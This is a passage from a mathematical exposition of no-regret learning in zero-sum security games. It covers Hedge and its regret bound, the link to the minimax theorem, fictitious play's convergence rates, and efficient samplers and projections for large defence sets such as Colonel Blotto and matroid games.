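> R(defender) = Σₜ A(pₜ, qₜ) − minᵢ Σₜ A(i, qₜ).

The first line is the total gain from repeating the best single strike in every round, minus the attacker's actual gain. The second line is the defender's actual loss minus the loss under the best single defence.

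Suppose the guard in the three-site game stands at site 1 on 60 days out of 100 and at site 2 on the other 40. Striking site 1 every day would have gained 6 × 40 = 240, and striking site 2 every day would have gained 4 × 60 = 240. An attacker who gained only 200 has a regret of 40, or 0.4 per day. Regret can also be negative. An attacker who foresaw the guard's position each morning would have gained 480, for a regret of −240. Regret is measured against the best fixed site rather than this foresighted attacker because no rule could hope to match 480.

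A rule is *no-regret* if its average regret, R/T, tends to zero whatever the opponent does.

### The Hedge update

Hedge is the standard example. An attacker with n strategies starts by giving each a probability of 1/n. After round t, the attacker works out the gain gₜ(j) = A(pₜ, j) that each strategy j would have earned, multiplies that strategy's probability by an exponential of the gain, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

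> qₜ₊₁(j) = qₜ(j) exp(η gₜ(j)) / Σₖ qₜ(k) exp(η gₜ(k)).

The number η is the *step size*. A large step puts nearly all the probability on the strategy with the highest total so far, while a tiny step keeps the mixture close to uniform for a long time. A defender wants a small payoff, so they can use the same rule with −η in place of η.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, applied the rule to repeated games. They derived it from Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, which combines predictions, and noted that Fudenberg and Levine had independently proposed an equivalent rule for games. Beaglehole, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Equilibria*, distinguish Hedge, where the player's move is the mixture itself, from a version that draws one pure strategy from the mixture in each round. The sampled version has regret of the same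 order with high probability. A computer that simulates both sides of a small game can calculate the expected gains, so it does not need to sample.

### Why the regret stays small

Suppose that all gains lie between 0 and 1. The proof follows one number, the *potential*, which is the sum of the attacker's weights before rescaling. Let Gₜ(j) be the total gain of strategy j over the first t rounds, and let

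> W(t) = Σⱼ exp(η Gₜ(j)).

At the start every total is zero, so W(0) = n. W(T) is at least its largest term, exp(η maxⱼ G(j)), where G(j) is strategy j's total over all T rounds. So if some strategy did very well, the potential must have grown a great deal.

It can grow a great deal only if Hedge did well too. In round t the potential grows by the factor

> W(t)/W(t − 1) = Σⱼ qₜ(j) exp(η gₜ(j)),

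which is the average of exp(η gₜ(j)) when the attacker draws j from Hedge's own mixture. A result known as Hoeffding's lemma bounds this average. For a random number X between 0 and 1 with mean m, the average of exp(ηX) is at most exp(ηm + η²/8). To see why, take the logarithm of the average and treat it as a function of η. It starts at 0 with slope m, and its second derivative is the variance of X under a reweighted distribution. A number confined to [0, 1] has a variance of at most 1/4, and integrating twice gives η²/8.

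The mean m in round t is Hedge's own expected gain, A(pₜ, qₜ). Multiplying the growth factors of all T rounds and taking logarithms therefore gives

> η maxⱼ G(j) ≤ ln W(T) ≤ ln n + η Σₜ A(pₜ, qₜ) + η²T/8.

Dividing by η and rearranging gives the regret bound:

> R(attacker) ≤ (ln n)/η + ηT/8.

A small step makes the first term large because Hedge is slow to find the good strategies. A large step makes the second term large because Hedge overreacts to each round. The two are equal at η = √(8 ln n / T), where their sum is

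> R(attacker) ≤ √(T ln n / 2).

The average regret is then at most √(ln n / (2T)), which tends to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Squaring the number of strategies n doubles ln n, and so doubles the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy.

The standard reference for this theorem is a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) restates it for payoffs between 0 and L, where the second term becomes L²ηT/8. Freund and Schapire's 1996 analysis had a looser constant and bounded the average regret by √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n)/T.

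The best step size depends on T, which the user may not know in advance. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, proved that the shrinking step √(4 ln n / t) in round t keeps the regret below √(T ln n) at every T. This bound is √2 times the tuned bound, so guaranteeing the same accuracy without knowing T takes about twice as many rounds.

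The proof does not depend on how the gains arise, so it still holds if the opponent knows that the attacker uses Hedge, and even if the opponent sees the mixture qₜ before choosing a reply. One way of solving the game relies on the opponent seeing qₜ first.

### From regret to the equilibrium gap

Let p̄ and q̄ be the average strategies, meaning the averages of the T mixtures that each side played. When we add the two regrets, the term Σₜ A(pₜ, qₜ) appears once with each sign and cancels:

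> R(attacker) + R(defender) = maxⱼ Σₜ A(pₜ, j) − minᵢ Σₜ A(i, qₜ).

The expected payoff is linear in each side's probabilities, so the total gain of strike j against the T defences is T times its gain against the average defence, A(p̄, j). The same holds for the defender. Dividing by T gives

> maxⱼ A(p̄, j) − minᵢ A(i, q̄) = (R(attacker) + R(defender))/T.

The left side is the equilibrium gap of the average strategies. It equals the sum of the average regrets, as *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) also notes, so any upper bound on that sum is an upper bound on the gap. If each side has an average regret of at most 0.05, the average defence concedes at most 0.1 more than the game value. The equality needs a zero-sum game, because only then do both regrets contain the same payoff, which cancels when they are added.

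This also proves the minimax theorem. For any pair of strategies p̄ and q̄,

> maxⱼ A(p̄, j) ≥ min over p of max over q of A(p, q) ≥ max over q of min over p of A(p, q) ≥ minᵢ A(i, q̄).

The outer inequalities hold because p̄ and q̄ are particular choices of p and q. The middle one holds because a player never does worse by choosing second. If both sides use Hedge, the two ends differ by the sum of the players' average regrets, which tends to zero as T grows. The two middle quantities do not depend on T, so they are equal. This proves von Neumann's theorem, and the same algorithm computes the strategies. Freund and Schapire gave a proof of this kind in 1996 and again in their journal paper, *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). In the 1996 version, only the defender learns, and the attacker chooses the most damaging reply in each round.

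### Who learns and who replies

If one side learns and the other best-responds to the learner's current mixture, the best responder cannot have positive regret, because its choice in each round does at least as well as any fixed strategy would have done in that round. The gap is then at most the learner's average regret.

Letting the attacker learn is often convenient in security games. An attacker with one strike has one strategy per site, so Hedge needs only one probability for each. The defender never has to list the feasible defence sets, because in each round the oracle finds one that is a best response to the current attack, and the computer stores it.

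With 10 guards and 100 targets, if only the attacker learns, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 1% of the payoff range after (ln 100)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 23,000 rounds. If the defender also ran Hedge over all 1.7 × 10¹³ assignments, the sum of the two bounds would guarantee the same gap after about 294,000 rounds. The increase is modest because the bound contains only the logarithm of the number of assignments. However, the defender would have to store and update 17 trillion weights in every round, so running Hedge requires some way of exploiting the structure of the assignments.

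Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky (2017), in *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games*, apply the one-sided arrangement to search games. In their introductory example, someone hides an explosive device in one of n boxes, each with a known search cost, and a searcher opens the boxes one by one. With 20 boxes, the hider has 20 strategies and the searcher has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. The searcher can still find a best response easily by dividing the probability that each box contains the device by that box's search cost, then opening the boxes in decreasing order of the result. Each round of learning therefore requires little more than sorting the boxes.

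They also change the accuracy guarantee. The Hedge bound limits the error as a fraction of the payoff range, so if the game value is only 2% of that range, an error of 1% of the range is half the value. Their version of multiplicative weights instead comes within a factor of 1 + ε of the value. In their experiments on the box game, it compared well with Freund and Schapire's algorithm.

Best-responding to a learner in each round also gains an opponent nearly as much as possible. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) compares a player who does this with one who knows the learner's rule and plans the whole sequence in advance. For a defender facing a learning attacker, best responses keep the loss at or below the game value in every round. No plan can reduce the average loss below the game value by more than the attacker's average regret.

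### The three-site game by hand

Suppose the attacker in the three-site game learns with Hedge at step size 0.5 while the guard best-responds. Hedge's bound holds for gains between 0 and 1, so the attacker divides the gains by 6 before updating. The losses below are on the original scale.

The attacker starts by striking each site with probability 1/3. Guarding site 1 saves 6/3 = 2 on average, compared with 1.33 at site 2 and 0.33 at site 3, so the guard goes to site 1. The attacker's scaled gains from striking sites 1, 2 and 3 are then 0, 4/6 and 1/6. Hedge multiplies the weights by exp(0) = 1, exp(0.333) ≈ 1.396 and exp(0.083) ≈ 1.087. Dividing the new weights by their sum gives attack probabilities of (0.287, 0.401, 0.312).

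Guarding site 1 would now save 6 × 0.287 ≈ 1.72 and guarding site 2 would save 4 × 0.401 ≈ 1.60, so the guard stays at site 1. After the next update the savings are 1.45 and 1.89, so the guard moves to site 2.

| Round | Attack on sites 1, 2 and 3 | Guard | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | Site 1 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.287, 0.401, 0.312 | Site 1 | 1.92 |
| 3 | 0.242, 0.472, 0.286 | Site 2 | 1.74 |
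| 4 | 0.338, 0.399, 0.263 | Site 1 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 0.286, 0.472, 0.242 | Site 2 | 1.96 |

After three rounds the average defence is (2/3, 1/3, 0), and the attacker's best reply is to strike site 2, which gains 2.67. The average attack is about (0.288, 0.402, 0.311), and the defender's best reply is to guard site 1, which leaves a loss of 1.92. The gap between these two values is about 0.75.

The two players' average regrets add up to the same number, 0.75. The attacker gained 5.32 over the three rounds but would have gained 8 by always striking site 2, so its average regret is 0.89. The guard's average regret is −0.14, negative because the guard did better than any fixed post would have done.

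After five rounds, the guard has stood at site 1 three times and at site 2 twice, so the average defence is (0.6, 0.4, 0), which is exactly optimal. The guard then repeats this five-round pattern for the rest of the game. The gap after round 5 is still 0.45 because the attacker has wasted many strikes on site 3. The attacker gradually stops striking there, and the gap falls to about 0.098 after 200 rounds.

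The gap never falls below about 0.074. With a step of 0.5, the probability of a strike on site 1 keeps changing as the guard moves, eventually cycling between about 0.34 and 0.50. It averages 0.419 instead of the optimal 0.4. A smaller step would reduce these swings. The regret bound also stays above zero with a fixed step of 0.5, because its second term contributes 6 × 0.5/8 = 0.375 to the guaranteed gap, however many rounds there are.

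To guarantee a gap of 0.1, the step must suit the number of rounds. With the tuned step, the bound on the original scale is 6√(ln 3 / (2T)), so we need

> T ≥ 36 × ln 3 / (2 × 0.1²) ≈ 1,980,

with a step of about 0.067. If both sides learned, the guarantee would take four times as many rounds, about 7,910. These figures are pessimistic for this game, where even the badly tuned step reached a gap of 0.1 in about 190 rounds. They have to cover every game with three possible strikes and the same payoff range, against any opponent.

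### Reporting and checking the defence

The theorem applies to average strategies, and the defence from a single round can be much worse. In the hand-run example, the guard stands at one site in each round. Keeping the guard at any one site permanently would concede 4 or 6.

When both sides learn, the defence from a single round may be bad even though it is a mixture. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) describes a result of Bailey and Piliouras about a family of rules that includes Hedge. If the step size is fixed and the equilibrium uses every strategy, the mixtures of successive rounds circle the equilibrium at a growing distance and move towards the boundary, where some probabilities are close to zero. Their average still approaches the equilibrium. Under some modified rules, the mixture from the latest round (the last iterate)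 also converges.

If the defender best-responded in each round, the average defence is a list of T feasible sets, one per round. To use it, the defender picks a round uniformly at random each day and protects the set from that round. The defender doesn't need to decompose a coverage vector, because the list already gives a mixture of feasible sets.

Two best-response calls, one against p̄ and one against q̄, are enough to compute the gap and bound the game value from both sides at any point. After three rounds of the hand-run example, the value must lie between 1.92 and 2.67. The two strategies need not come from the same round, so a user can keep the best defence and the best attack found so far and stop once their bounds are close enough.

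The check requires exact best responses. An oracle that misses the defender's best reply to q̄ will overstate the lower figure and make the gap look too small. The check does not depend on the regret proof, the step size or the correctness of the learning code. If a programming error spoiled the updates, the gap would stay large.

### Small mixtures that are nearly optimal

The one-sided arrangement also shows that a defender can do well with a short list of sets. Scale the payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the attacker has N possible attacks and learns by Hedge. After T rounds the defender has a list of T sets, and choosing uniformly from it concedes at most √(ln N / (2T)) more than the game value. For an error of at most γ, it is enough to have

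> T ≥ (ln N)/(2γ²).

The number of feasible defence sets does not appear in this formula.

Lipton and Young, in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory*, reached the same number without a learning algorithm, and they credit Althöfer with finding the result independently. In their proof, the defender draws k sets at random from an optimal mixture and then chooses uniformly among them. Any one attack's gains against the k sets are independent, each with expected value at most v, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that their average reaches v + γ is at most exp(−2kγ²). With N attacks, the expected number that reach v + γ is at most N exp(−2kγ²), which is less than 1 if k is larger than (ln N)/(2γ²). At least one possible draw therefore keeps every attack's average gain below v + γ.

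The sampling proof starts from an optimal mixture, so it shows only that a good short list exists. Hedge with a best-response oracle finds one. The list may contain repeats, so choosing uniformly from it can produce unequal probabilities. In the hand-run example, the list 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 gives exactly the optimal probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

For 100 targets, one strike and an error of 5% of the payoff range, the formula gives about 920 sets, out of 1.7 × 10¹³. Xu's ellipsoid argument gives a stronger result in this case, because it shows that an exactly optimal mixture needs at most 101 sets. The formula is more useful when there are many possible attacks and their losses do not add up, because coverage vectors then no longer describe the game. For the 75 million ways to strike five of 100 targets, it gives about 3,630 sets at the same relative error.

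### Fictitious play

*Fictitious play*, an older method that George Brown introduced in 1951, has no step size. In every round, each side best-responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average strategies converge to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game. Hedge becomes fictitious play as its step size tends to infinity, when all the probability goes to the strategy with the best record. *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, a survey by Arora, Hazan and Kale, describes multiplicative weights as a soft version of fictitious play.

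The regret guarantee fails without the softening. If the attacker in the three-site game always strikes the site with the best record so far, breaking ties in favour of site 1, a guard who knows this can always protect that site, and the attacker never gains anything. Over each block of five rounds, a fixed strike on site 1 or site 2 would have averaged 2.4 per round, so the attacker's regret keeps growing at that average rate.

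This rule also produces a poor average attack. The guard's average is the optimal (0.6, 0.4, 0), but the strikes have the same average, and a guard who stays at site 1 concedes only 1.6 to it. The gap at the end of each block is 0.8, no matter how long the game lasts. A user who replaced Hedge with this rule in the one-sided arrangement would have an optimal defence but could never confirm that it was optimal. Robinson's theorem applies to true fictitious play, in which neither side sees the other's current move.

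The theorem's guaranteed rate of convergence is very slow. For a game with m strategies on one side and n on the other, the gap after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). In the three-site game this is t^(−1/4), so cutting the guaranteed gap to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many for Hedge. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2) in all zero-sum games, which would match Hedge's rate.

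Rock-paper-scissors shows how a square-root rate can arise. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) reports that both players choose the first move once, the second three times, the third five times, the first seven times, and so on. Each run has to be longer than the last because a longer history takes more rounds to outweigh. Wang's formulas give a gap of 4/(3√t) at the end of each full cycle of three runs, or about 0.044 after 900 rounds.

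The conjecture failed in stages. In *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), Daskalakis and Pan found a game with n strategies per side in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/n). The payoff is 1 if the two sides choose the same strategy and 0 otherwise, so best responses often tie, and the slow rate depends on breaking these ties in a carefully chosen, changing way. In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019), Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono argued that a more precise form of the conjecture was probably still true, and proved the t^(−1/2) rate for this game and similar ones when each player breaks ties by a fixed order. Lazarsfeld and colleagues later proved the same rate for generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors when both players start from the same strategy, however they break ties.

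Wang then disproved the weaker form as well, with a game in which each side has ten strategies, the gap shrinks as t^(−1/3), and no ties occur after the first round. The game joins three copies of rock-paper-scissors. Play stays in one copy for a long time before moving to the next, and the payoffs between the copies undo part of the progress each time.

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended the idea to a family of games. They start from rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly add a few strategies that reset the relative scores, so that play goes through its slow early phases again. After a prescribed first move, every best response is unique. They also verified the construction in the proof-checking language Lean.

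| Strategies per side | Rate at which the gap shrinks | Increase in rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | t^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| 11 | t^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| 20 | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |
| 76 | t^(−1/8) | 256 times |

The family is infinite, so no single power of t bounds the gap of fictitious play in all zero-sum games, even when there are no ties. Abernethy and colleagues leave open how slow fictitious play can be for a given number of strategies under a fixed tie-breaking rule, and which features of a game ensure Karlin's rate. Until someone answers these questions, a user who wants a guaranteed number of rounds for an arbitrary security game has to replace fictitious play with a less simple method that requires choosing a step size.

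## Running the updates when the sets are too many to list

Hedge needs few rounds relative to the number of strategies, but with 10 guards and 100 targets, a direct implementation would have to update 17 trillion weights in every round. If the attacker has only one strike, running Hedge for the attacker instead avoids this problem, because the attacker has just 100 strategies. But an attacker with five strikes has 75 million, and in some games both players have trillions.

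If a set's payoff is the sum of its sites' payoffs, a computer can draw sets from the Hedge distribution without listing them all. Alternatively, it can update one probability per site instead of one weight per set, or add random noise to the site totals and call a best-response oracle.

### One multiplier per site

Suppose the defender runs Hedge over the feasible defence sets, and the attacker strikes site i with probability aₜ(i) in round t. Protecting the set S saves the sum of aₜ(i)w(i) over the sites in S. What the attack would gain with no guards is the same for every S, so it cancels when Hedge rescales the weights. After several rounds, the weight of S is therefore proportional to

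> exp(η Σ V(i)) = Π λ(i), with λ(i) = exp(η V(i)),

where the sum and the product run over the sites in S, and V(i) is the total that guarding site i would have saved so far. The computer needs to store only the multipliers λ(i). In each round it multiplies λ(i) by exp(η aₜ(i)w(i)), so 100 numbers determine all 17 trillion weights.

Gupta, Goemans and Jaillet (2016), in *Solving Combinatorial Games using Products, Projections and Lexicographically Optimal Bases*, turn this observation into a general method. Dividing a set's product by the *normalising sum*, the total of the products over all feasible sets, gives the set's probability. The coverage of site i is the total over the sets that contain i, divided by the same sum. A subroutine that computes these totals is therefore enough to run Hedge exactly.

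### The normalising sum for k-site sets

If the defender can protect any k sites, a short table gives the normalising sum. Let E(j, m) be the total of the products over all j-site subsets of the first m sites. Each of these subsets either leaves out site m or combines it with j − 1 earlier sites, so

> E(j, m) = E(j, m − 1) + λ(m) E(j − 1, m − 1),

where E(0, m) = 1, and E(j, m) = 0 if j is larger than m. This way of building a large answer from stored smaller ones is called *dynamic programming*.

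Take two guards and four sites with multipliers 4, 3, 2 and 1:

| Sites included so far | Total over single sites | Total over pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 12 |
| 1 to 3 | 9 | 26 |
| 1 to 4 | 10 | 35 |

The last entry, for example, is 26 + 1 × 9 = 35. The pair of sites 1 and 2 has a product of 12, so its probability is 12/35.

To draw a pair, the computer works backwards through the table. Pairs that contain site 4 make up 9 of the total of 35, so it includes site 4 with probability 9/35. If it does, it places the remaining guard at site 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. If it leaves out site 4, it still has two guards to place among three sites, and it includes site 3 with probability 14/26. Multiplying the probabilities of these choices gives each pair its correct probability. For instance, the computer draws sites 3 and 4 together with probability 9/35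 × 2/9 = 2/35.

For 10 guards and 100 targets, the table has about 1,000 entries. In this case the computer doesn't need to draw sets during the learning. It can calculate the coverage of each site (24/35, 21/35, 16/35 and 9/35 in the four-site example) and let the attacker best-respond to that. Beaglehole and colleagues credit Warmuth and Kuzmin with the first efficient version of Hedge for k-site sets, in 2008.

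### Colonel Blotto

In the *Colonel Blotto* game, which Émile Borel described in 1921, two colonels each divide a number of soldiers among k battlefields. Whoever sends more soldiers to a battlefield wins its value. The game extends the security model to sites where the strength of the guard matters as well as its presence. Each colonel can divide 100 soldiers among 10 battlefields in about 4.3 trillion ways.

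The payoff still adds up over battlefields, so the same approach works. For each battlefield h and each number of soldiers x, a colonel's program records H(h, x), the total that x soldiers would have won there in past rounds. Let F(h, y) be the sum of the weights over all ways to place y soldiers on the first h battlefields. Splitting the sum by the number x sent to battlefield h gives

> F(h, y) = Σ exp(η H(h, x)) F(h − 1, y − x), summed over x from 0 to y.

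The program then draws the number of soldiers for the last battlefield, with probabilities proportional to the terms of this sum, and works backwards through the other battlefields with the soldiers that remain. With n soldiers, filling the table directly takes time of order n²k per round. The fast Fourier transform, a standard method for sums of this form, reduces that to order nk log n.

Beaglehole and colleagues also give a version for very large armies. An extra soldier never makes a colonel win less, so F(h, y) never decreases as y grows. Their program therefore stores a new value only when the sum has grown by a small percentage, and finds the next such point by repeatedly halving the search range. The running time then depends on the logarithm of n instead of n.

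The rounding makes the draws slightly inaccurate. Suppose the true and approximate distributions differ by at most δ in the probability of any event, and payoffs are at most L. Beaglehole and colleagues show that the error then adds regret of order δL per round. For the final gap to be at most ε, δ must therefore be no more than a fraction of ε/L.

### A random walk for matroids

Tables of this kind do not work for every feasible family. When the quotas form a matroid, exactly summing the weights of all the bases is intractable in general, but a random walk can sample bases with nearly the right probabilities.

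The walk starts from any basis. At each step it removes one of the k sites at random, then lists every site that would make the set a basis again, including the one just removed. It adds one of these, with probability proportional to its multiplier. In the four-site example, suppose the guards are at sites 1 and 4, and the walk removes site 4. The candidates are sites 2, 3 and 4, with multipliers 3, 2 and 1, so the walk adds one of them, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 respectively.

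To see why this leads to the Hedge distribution, suppose two neighbouring bases share the sites C, and one also contains u while the other contains v. The chance of moving from C plus u to C plus v is proportional to λ(v), and the chance of moving back is proportional to λ(u), with the same constant. If the bases have their Hedge probabilities, the flow in each direction is proportional to the product of the multipliers in C, times λ(u)λ(v). The flows cancel, so the distribution does not change.

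The walk is useful only if it gets close to this distribution quickly. Anari, Liu, Oveis Gharan and Vinzant proved in 2019 that it does so for every matroid, settling a conjecture of Mihail and Vazirani. Later work lowered the bound on the number of steps needed to k times a slowly growing logarithmic factor.

The walk seems to do badly in Colonel Blotto because it changes only a few battlefields at a time. A colonel with k more soldiers than the enemy can win everywhere by sending one extra soldier to each battlefield, but finding that plan requires coordinating changes across all of them. Beaglehole and colleagues report that the walk converged very slowly in simulations, even in small games.

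### Running times and accuracy

When both sides sample, each draws one pure strategy per round and learns from the other's draw. The average strategies are then the two lists of drawn moves, and the guarantee holds with high probability. The table gives the times Beaglehole and colleagues obtain for a gap of ε, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of soldiers or targets, k is the number of battlefields or guards, and L is the largest payoff.

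| Game and method | Time for a gap of ε | Effect of halving ε | Earlier exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blotto, full table | n k² L² / ε² | 4 times as long | n¹³ k¹⁴ |
| Blotto, rounded table | k⁴ L⁷ log⁴ n / ε⁶ | 64 times as long | n¹³ k¹⁴ |
| Matroid security game | k³ L⁴ log³ n / ε⁴ | 16 times as long | n⁴ k² |

Each case takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds. The higher powers arise because each round takes more computation as the record of past play gets longer. With the rounded Blotto table, the work per round grows with the square of the number of rounds, which raises the total work from order 1/ε² to 1/ε⁶.

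This dependence limits how useful the logarithms are. Suppose there are ten battlefields worth 1 each and the colonels accept a gap of 1, a tenth of the total value. By the formulas in the table, again ignoring the logarithms, the rounded table is faster only when the armies exceed about ten million soldiers. For a gap of 0.1, they must exceed about 100 billion. The full table is therefore better for most armies, and it is still far faster than the earlier exact method.

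The comparison for matroid security games is closer. With 10 guards, 100 targets and a gap of 1% of the largest payoff, the formula for sampling gives about 10¹³, compared with 10¹⁰ for the exact method. With 10,000 targets, it gives about 8 × 10¹³, compared with 10¹⁸ for the exact method. Sampling therefore suits games with many targets and modest accuracy requirements. The formula also assumes that many targets share the same payoffs and that the program can quickly find which sites would complete a set. In general, the program has to test every site, which adds a term proportional to n.

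### Updating probabilities and projecting back

The second approach never works with sets at all during the learning. Consider an attacker with r strikes who keeps only the probability a(i) of striking each site. Some mixture of attacks achieves these probabilities exactly when each lies between 0 and 1 and they sum to at most r. If g(i) is the expected gain from a strike on site i against the current defence, the attacker updates

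> b(i) = a(i) exp(η g(i)).

The new numbers may exceed 1 or sum to more than r. The attacker therefore replaces them with the closest achievable list, using *relative entropy* as the measure of distance:

> D(a ‖ b) = Σᵢ [a(i) ln(a(i)/b(i)) − a(i) + b(i)].

This replacement is called a *projection*. If the attacker has one strike and always uses it, projecting means dividing by the sum, which gives ordinary Hedge.

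For r strikes, we first consider each site separately. The derivative of site i's term with respect to a(i) is ln(a(i)/b(i)), which is negative when a(i) is below b(i) and positive when it is above. The best value between 0 and 1 is therefore b(i), or 1 if b(i) exceeds 1. If these capped values sum to at most r, they are the answer.

Otherwise, the attacker has to reduce them. Charge a price θ for each unit of probability, so that the derivative becomes ln(a(i)/b(i)) + θ. It is zero at a(i) = b(i) exp(−θ), and with the cap at 1 the solution has the form

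> a(i) = min(μ b(i), 1), with μ = exp(−θ).

As μ falls from 1 to 0, the sum of these values falls continuously from more than r to 0, so some μ makes it exactly r. No achievable list is closer to b than the solution for this μ. Any achievable list uses at most r units of probability, so its charges are no higher than the solution's. If it were also closer to b, its distance plus charges would be smaller than the solution's, but we chose the solution to minimise that total.

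Take b = (0.5, 0.9, 2.0) and r = 2. The capped values 0.5, 0.9 and 1 sum to 2.4, which is too much. Scaling all three original numbers to sum to 2 would turn the last into 1.18, so it has to stay at the cap of 1. One unit remains for the other two, which sum to 1.4. Hence μ = 1/1.4 ≈ 0.714 and

> a = (0.357, 0.643, 1).

Capping first and then scaling everything down does not give the projection. It gives (0.417, 0.75, 0.833), which is also achievable but is 0.458 from b, while the true projection is 0.370 from b. In general, the program can sort the sites by b(i) and cap the largest one at a time until the rest fit. A method that Bahamondes and Dahan derived for their gas-network study avoids the sorting and runs in time proportional to the number of sites.

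### Why projecting does not spoil the regret bound

The proof follows the distance from the attacker's current list to a fixed attack a\*. Suppose the gains g(i) lie between 0 and 1 and the step η is at most 1. The update changes the distance D(a\* ‖ a) by

> −η Σᵢ a\*(i) g(i) + Σᵢ a(i) (exp(η g(i)) − 1).

Since exp(z) − 1 is at most z + z² for z between 0 and 1, the distance falls by at least η times the amount by which a\* would have beaten the current list in that round, minus η²r. Projecting cannot undo this decrease, because moving to the closest point of a convex set never increases the relative-entropy distance to a point already in the set.

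If the attacker starts with probability r/n at each of n sites, the distance to an attack on r definite sites is r ln(n/r). With at least three sites per strike, no attack is further away. The total progress over T rounds cannot exceed the starting distance, so

> R(attacker) ≤ r ln(n/r)/η + η r T,

and the best step size gives 2r√(T ln(n/r)).

The projection bound sometimes requires more rounds than Hedge over sets of sites and sometimes fewer. With 100 sites, five strikes and an average regret of 1% of the payoff range, it requires about 120,000 rounds, compared with 91,000 for Hedge. With 20 strikes, it requires about 64,000, compared with 239,000.

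The two rules also produce different coverage. In the four-site example, suppose each site starts with coverage of 0.5 and the updates multiply these values by 4, 3, 2 and 1. The projection for two guards is (0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2). Hedge over pairs gives about (0.69, 0.60, 0.46, 0.26), which is closer to uniform. The defender still has to decompose the projected vector into feasible sets before using it.

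Gupta and colleagues extend the projection to matroids. Their algorithm starts with a small multiple of the updated numbers and raises them all in proportion. When a group of sites reaches its limit, the algorithm fixes the values in that group and keeps raising the others. Suppose sites 1 and 2 are in one district, which can have at most one guard, and the updated numbers for sites 1 to 4 are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The values for sites 1 and 2 reach their joint limit at about 0.57 and 0.43, and those for sites 3 and 4 keep rising to 0.67 and 0.33.

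When the limits depend only on how many sites a group contains, this takes time of order n². For a general matroid, Gupta and colleagues prove a bound that grows as n⁷, so the random walk may be faster.

Sampling is slower than an older method when n guards have to be matched to n sites. Beaglehole and colleagues use a sampler derived from one by Jerrum, Sinclair and Vigoda, which takes on the order of n⁷ time per draw. They concede that the resulting algorithm is hardly practical and point to the older method, PermELearn, which takes on the order of n⁴ time per round. PermELearn keeps a probability for every guard–site pair and rebalances these probabilities after each update.

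### Follow the perturbed leader

Both approaches so far require a special algorithm for each feasible family, either to add up weights or to project. Many defenders already have a program that finds the heaviest feasible set for given site weights. Kalai and Vempala (2005), in *Efficient Algorithms for Online Decision Problems*, showed how to learn using only such a program, building on an idea James Hannan published in 1957.

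*Following the leader* means always playing the set with the best record so far. It fails against an opponent who can predict the choice, as the guard did against such an attacker in the discussion of fictitious play. *Follow the perturbed leader* uses random noise to make the choice harder to predict. In each round, the defender adds a fresh random number between 0 and B to each site's total savings V(i), then plays the feasible set with the largest noisy total.

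Suppose that guarding sites 1, 2 and 3 in the three-site game would have saved 12, 11 and 2 so far, and that B = 10. Without noise, the guard would always choose site 1. With noise, the guard chooses site 2 if site 2's random number exceeds site 1's by more than 1, which happens with probability 9²/(2 × 10²) = 0.405. Site 3 is too far behind to be chosen. The guard therefore protects site 1 with probability 0.595 and site 2 with probability 0.405, without having to calculate these probabilities.

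The first of the regret bound's two parts is the regret of a hypothetical defender who could include the coming round in the totals before choosing. Without noise, this defender would have no regret, because each choice would be the best for all rounds so far, including the current one. With noise and k guards, the regret is at most kB, the most that the random numbers can add to a set's total.

The real defender does not know the coming round. If the attacker has one strike worth at most 1, a round adds at most 1 in total to the expected savings across all the sites. Shifting the totals by that amount changes the outcome of the noisy choice with probability at most 1/B, and each change costs at most 1. Over T rounds,

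> R(defender) ≤ kB + T/B,

in expectation, and B = √(T/k) gives 2√(kT).

With 10 guards and 100 targets, the defender needs about 400,000 rounds by this bound to reach an average regret of 0.01, compared with 152,000 for Hedge. Gupta and colleagues likewise describe the method as fast to run but with worse regret. The extra rounds may well be worthwhile, since each one only requires picking the 10 largest of 100 noisy totals.

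One drawback is that the defender can draw from the mixture but never sees it, so an attacker meant to best-respond to the mixture would have to estimate it from many draws. It is simpler to let the attacker run a learning rule too and respond to the sets the defender plays. The noisy choice may also move the guards a lot from one round to the next. For settings where that is a problem, Kalai and Vempala give a lazy version that rarely changes the set.

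### What an oracle alone cannot do

Follow the perturbed leader needs only an optimiser, but a fast best-response oracle does not make every large game easy. *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) proves this for games with N strategies on each side and payoffs between 0 and 1. A program can look up any single payoff, or get a best response to any listed mixture, in one unit of time. Approximating the game value to within 1/4 still takes time of order √N in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors.

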